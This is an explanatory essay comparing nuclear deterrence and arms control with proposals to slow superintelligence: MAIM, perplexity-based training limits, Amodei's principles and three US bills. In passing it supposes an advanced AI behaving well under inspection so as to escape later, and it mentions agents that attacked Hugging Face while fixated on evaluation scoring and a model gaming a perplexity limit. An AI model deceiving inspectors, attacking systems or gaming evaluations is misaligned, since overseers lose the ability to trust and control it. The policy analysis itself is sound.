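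Even so, a virus can't plan, so it can't behave well during an inspection in order to get out later, as an advanced AI might. A laboratory can also keep a dangerous virus in a freezer for years without hurting its business, while an AI company that locked away its best model would give up most of what it hoped to sell.

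## Could deterrence and treaties work for AI as they did for nuclear weapons?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since August 1945. Deterrence, which prevents an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain, probably explains much of this, and treaties explain some of it. Researchers and AI companies have proposed versions of both for superintelligence.

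### Why mutual assured destruction held

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, exists when each of two rivals could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 nuclear warheads and a first strike destroys 95% of them. It still has 50, enough to ruin 50 cities, so an attacker would have to destroy almost all the warheads to avoid devastating retaliation.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains why nobody has been able to count on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. The attacker would have to sink every missile submarine, hit mobile launchers, destroy buried silos before their missiles launched, and shoot down any missiles that survived. Its leaders would also have to accept killing millions of people with fallout.

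Each side also had to know that the other could retaliate, because a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which kept each vulnerable to the other.

Luck also helped prevent nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

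### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that states have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They expect other states to sabotage such a project, and this threat should deter every state from trying to race ahead.

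The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

MAD threatens terrible punishment, whereas MAIM mostly threatens to make a project fail. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that success would be worth 100 to a country, failure would cost it *C*, and its chance of success is *p*. Trying is worthwhile if

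p > C / (100 + C)

If failure means nuclear retaliation, *C* might be 1,000, and the country needs to be more than 91% sure of success. If failure means a wrecked data centre, *C* might be 5, and a 5% chance of success is enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sabotage has to work nearly every time to deter the country if the prize is large and the punishment is small.

For MAIM to keep the peace, states would have to:

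- detect a rival's project in time;
- agree, at least tacitly, on the line that nobody may cross;
- be able to sabotage a project that crosses it;
- do so without starting a war.

Large data centres are the easiest to detect because satellites can see them. Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state watching chips and buildings could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. His objection gained support in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with far less computing power than outsiders had estimated, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Spies inside a company could learn more than a satellite, as Soviet spies did in the Manhattan Project, but a state couldn't be sure its spies had found everything.

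A red line is harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons, because recursive self-improvement is gradual, while a missile launch is obvious. Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how far the process has gone, and a foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to judge it better. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a line drawn at self-improvement might also leave too little time to respond. An earlier line would be safer, but states would have to agree on it before the danger was obvious.

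Sabotage is probably possible. Anthropic recently found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report. The fixes must have made its systems safer, but the number of issues suggests that a skilled intruder could have found many. Stopping a project for good is harder. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, broke about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. An AI company can also restore a model from a copy. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only if it came before the leading country had trained AI systems clever enough to keep it ahead.

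A strike by the United States on China, or the reverse, would be far more dangerous than one on Iraq or Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them. These measures would make a war less likely to start by mistake. But Pimpale expects direct attacks on data centres or researchers to start wars, and a government that believed this might not carry out its threat to attack.

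Moratto's doubt that a balance of power would bring stability also applies to MAIM, because a race for superintelligence may never reach a stalemate like MAD's. If the first superintelligence brought lasting dominance, a country close to building one would be tempted to speed up and hide its work, and its rival would be tempted to strike. Supporters of MAIM would point out that these stakes also make the threat of sabotage more believable. But even a believable threat can fail to deter, and the result could be war between nuclear powers.

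How much this matters depends on whether there will be a software intelligence explosion. If AI improves gradually, a lead of a few months is worth less, and neither side has much reason to gamble. MAIM therefore seems most stable in a slow race, where states need it least. In a fast race, it might delay a project by some months, which would be useful if governments used the time to negotiate.

### Could an AI lead weaken nuclear deterrence?

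A country far ahead in AI might also become able to disarm its nuclear rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "transparent ocean", in which AI finds submarines that now rely on stealth. AI might also locate mobile launchers or make missile defence much more effective. Any of these would make the rivals less sure that they could retaliate, and mutual assured destruction (MAD) depends on that confidence.

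Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. Large groups of radar satellites could look for the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the expected deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one.

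Pimpale gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, a country can overwhelm its rival's defences cheaply by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack. But he forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would only make the two prices equal.

Even a tenfold reduction in costs looks ambitious. The two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines spend between 31% and 51% of their money on producing what they sell, and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale replies that production also includes a good deal of office work, and that expensive components often contain cheap parts. Both points make a tenfold reduction more plausible,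 but AI would still have to remove most of the production cost to achieve it.

AI could be dangerous even before it can undermine nuclear deterrence. A government that merely feared losing its deterrent might build more warheads or prepare to launch on the first warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm like the one in 1983 more dangerous. It would also have a stronger reason to sabotage the leading country's AI.

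### What nuclear treaties achieved

The first and most ambitious attempt at nuclear arms control was the American plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the plan set no date for this, and the Soviet Union would have to stop its own programme in the meantime. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed.

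The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons but committed them to work towards disarmament. The others promised not to build any in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty was only partly responsible, because many countries also relied on American protection, and four of the nine are outside it. Still, it shows that an unequal agreement can last if both sides benefit.

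Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries are keeping their promises by weighing nuclear material, sealing containers, installing cameras and comparing what they find with each country's records. They try to notice quickly if anyone diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. This works well at sites they know about, but Iraq ran a large secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency later obtained wider powers in many countries.

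American and Soviet negotiators needed something they could count without entering each other's bases. Their 1972 agreement limited missile launchers, because satellites could see them. It didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries fitted more. Any limit on AI could fail in the same way if companies can make progress through something the limit doesn't cover.

### What could inspectors count?

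Advanced chips are scarce physical objects, so they are the obvious thing to count. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track shipments, keep inventories and require chips to report their location, mainly to keep the chips away from terrorists and hostile states. Inspectors could also count the chips in a data centre. But the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one, so a count would tell inspectors how much training a country could do at most, but not whether it is doing any.

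A treaty could instead limit the number of calculations used to train a model. American rules have used 10²⁶ calculations as a threshold for extra scrutiny, and a company can work out its own total from its records. However, Faisal reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that threshold. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit. If they keep reducing the computing power needed by a factor of 2.5 a year, after three years a company could train a model within the limit that would take about sixteen times as many calculations today.

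A limit on capability would avoid this, if anyone could measure capability well enough. OpenAI thinks it has found a way to do so.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people should keep building smarter AI within limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

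Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a model reads a passage and gives the next three pieces of text, or tokens, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64. The cube root of that, since there are three tokens, is 1/4, and turning it upside down gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. For *n* tokens, the formula is

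perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A better model might have given the same three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, for a perplexity of about 1.8. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies stop training at an agreed limit until they reach a particular safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own measurements, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68–0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If the loss is measured in natural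 logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 2.5 for the 2024 model GPT-4o.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures too and calls loss "an excellent research tool". But he thinks it would make a poor limit on its own, mainly because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Faisal gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities:

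| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well after pretraining but differ greatly in capability. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, similarly notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though they have improved quickly since.

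A limit on pretraining could therefore lead companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, much as the 1972 agreement left room for more warheads. Kaplan worries that this would be less safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were preoccupied with how an evaluation was scored, and reinforcement learning can encourage that sort of behaviour. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions that Anthropic is also concerned that companies would spend the waiting time inventing better training methods.

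Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so the first Z in the test passage makes its perplexity infinite, and the model complies with any limit. Auditors would spot this trick, but they would need access to the company's data and training methods to find subtler ones.

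Comparing companies is difficult even if everyone is honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 10. If one company splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 14, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. A simple solution is for an outside body to choose the test passages and measure loss per character.

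Despite their criticisms, Larsen and colleagues support the limit as part of a larger system. They expect any slowdown to leave companies with unused improvements, which could cause a burst of progress if someone lifted or broke the limit. But the delay would give researchers time, and nearly every other way of slowing AI has the same drawback. They would prefer to limit research into better pretraining algorithms as well.

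Faisal reports that Kaplan would combine a measure of the finished model's capabilities with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This covers more of what matters, but each added measure gives companies something else to dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a start by publishing figures for how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power.

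OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki did give a number and accepted some disadvantage to publish the data behind it, so Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is too harsh in concluding that the proposal amounts to having no limits. But the proposal doesn't bind anyone yet, and companies that compete this hard are unlikely to enforce it on themselves.

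### Amodei's principles and three bills

Binding rules would need a law. On the same day that Altman and Brockman made their proposal, Amodei published five principles for one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes them, and all five apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
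2. The government or licensed testers would test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Models would not be allowed past certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

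The fourth principle is the newest. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. A wait has little effect while new generations are months apart, but it would limit the pace if AI began to improve itself quickly. However clever the AI became, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says that a 14-day wait left him nearly speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. He supposes that self-improvement might take six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would give only 84 days to solve alignment, while six 90-day waits would give almost a year and a half. Anthropic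 has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which is a sacrifice whatever its competitors do.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with federal rules to protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These positions are much tougher than a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers a few weeks earlier. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that the leaked draft might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Lawmakers would be wise to give more weight to what the company lobbies for than to its chief executive's essays.

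Congress had three serious proposals to regulate AI by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
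| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Rep. Don Beyer and others | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a change from July, when the original FRONTIER Act was meant to replace a "patchwork" of state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

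The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles, and it would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow in that time from about one working week to 32 weeks.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would probably still need President Trump's signature. His administration has done more than his September remarks suggested it would. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to approving models, and that a White House group has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

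### Including China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, and Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, a six-week delay by every American company would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The United States could delay a few times for that long and still be ahead, but a pause of several years would last longer than its lead.

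A shared limit on AI capability would slow American companies first. Chinese companies could keep improving until they reached the limit, so the American lead would disappear within about a year. Pimpale argues that arms-control treaties have worked only when both sides bore similar costs, and that a leading country has no reason to sign one that helps only its rival. Baruch's plan had the opposite problem, because it required the country that was behind to stay behind.

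Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while tightening export controls on advanced chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and supports three bills on export controls. The controls would make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they also give China a reason to see talk of safety as another way to keep it behind.

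A deal modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer China something in return, such as access to more chips for civilian uses under inspection. But to check a limit on perplexity, inspectors would have to test each country's best models, and neither government is likely to give the other's experts access to them. Counting chips would be less intrusive but would reveal less.

More modest agreements are easier to reach. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, five years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't slow either country's AI development, but it could help prevent a runaway AI agent from being mistaken for an attack, and the two countries don't need to trust each other much to want that.

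### The case against slowing down

Delaying advanced AI could lead to more deaths from disease. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If advanced AI would eventually halve that number, postponing it by a year would result in about five million more deaths.

Gowers's figure of about eight million lives for every 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk implies that, on these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.06 points. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of over 10% could easily believe that an extra year of safety research would do that. LeCun puts the whole risk below 0.01%, so on his estimate no delay could cut it by that much. This rough comparison leaves out every other benefit of AI and every future generation,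 but it shows why reasonable people who agree about the value of a cure can disagree about a delay. Companies could also keep using existing models for medical research during a slowdown, which would reduce the harm from the delay.

The second drawback is lost advantage, for a company as well as a country. OpenAI says that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". That is a good argument for a law that slows every company, rather than for doing nothing. Jensen Huang opposed the September call for pacing, but he has an obvious interest in a fast race because his company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that AI developers use.

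Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it. Even OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products might also break antitrust law unless Congress allowed it. Costly audits and licences would entrench the leaders, but a fixed limit on capability would let smaller companies catch up, so a leader that wanted only to protect its position would have little reason to propose one.
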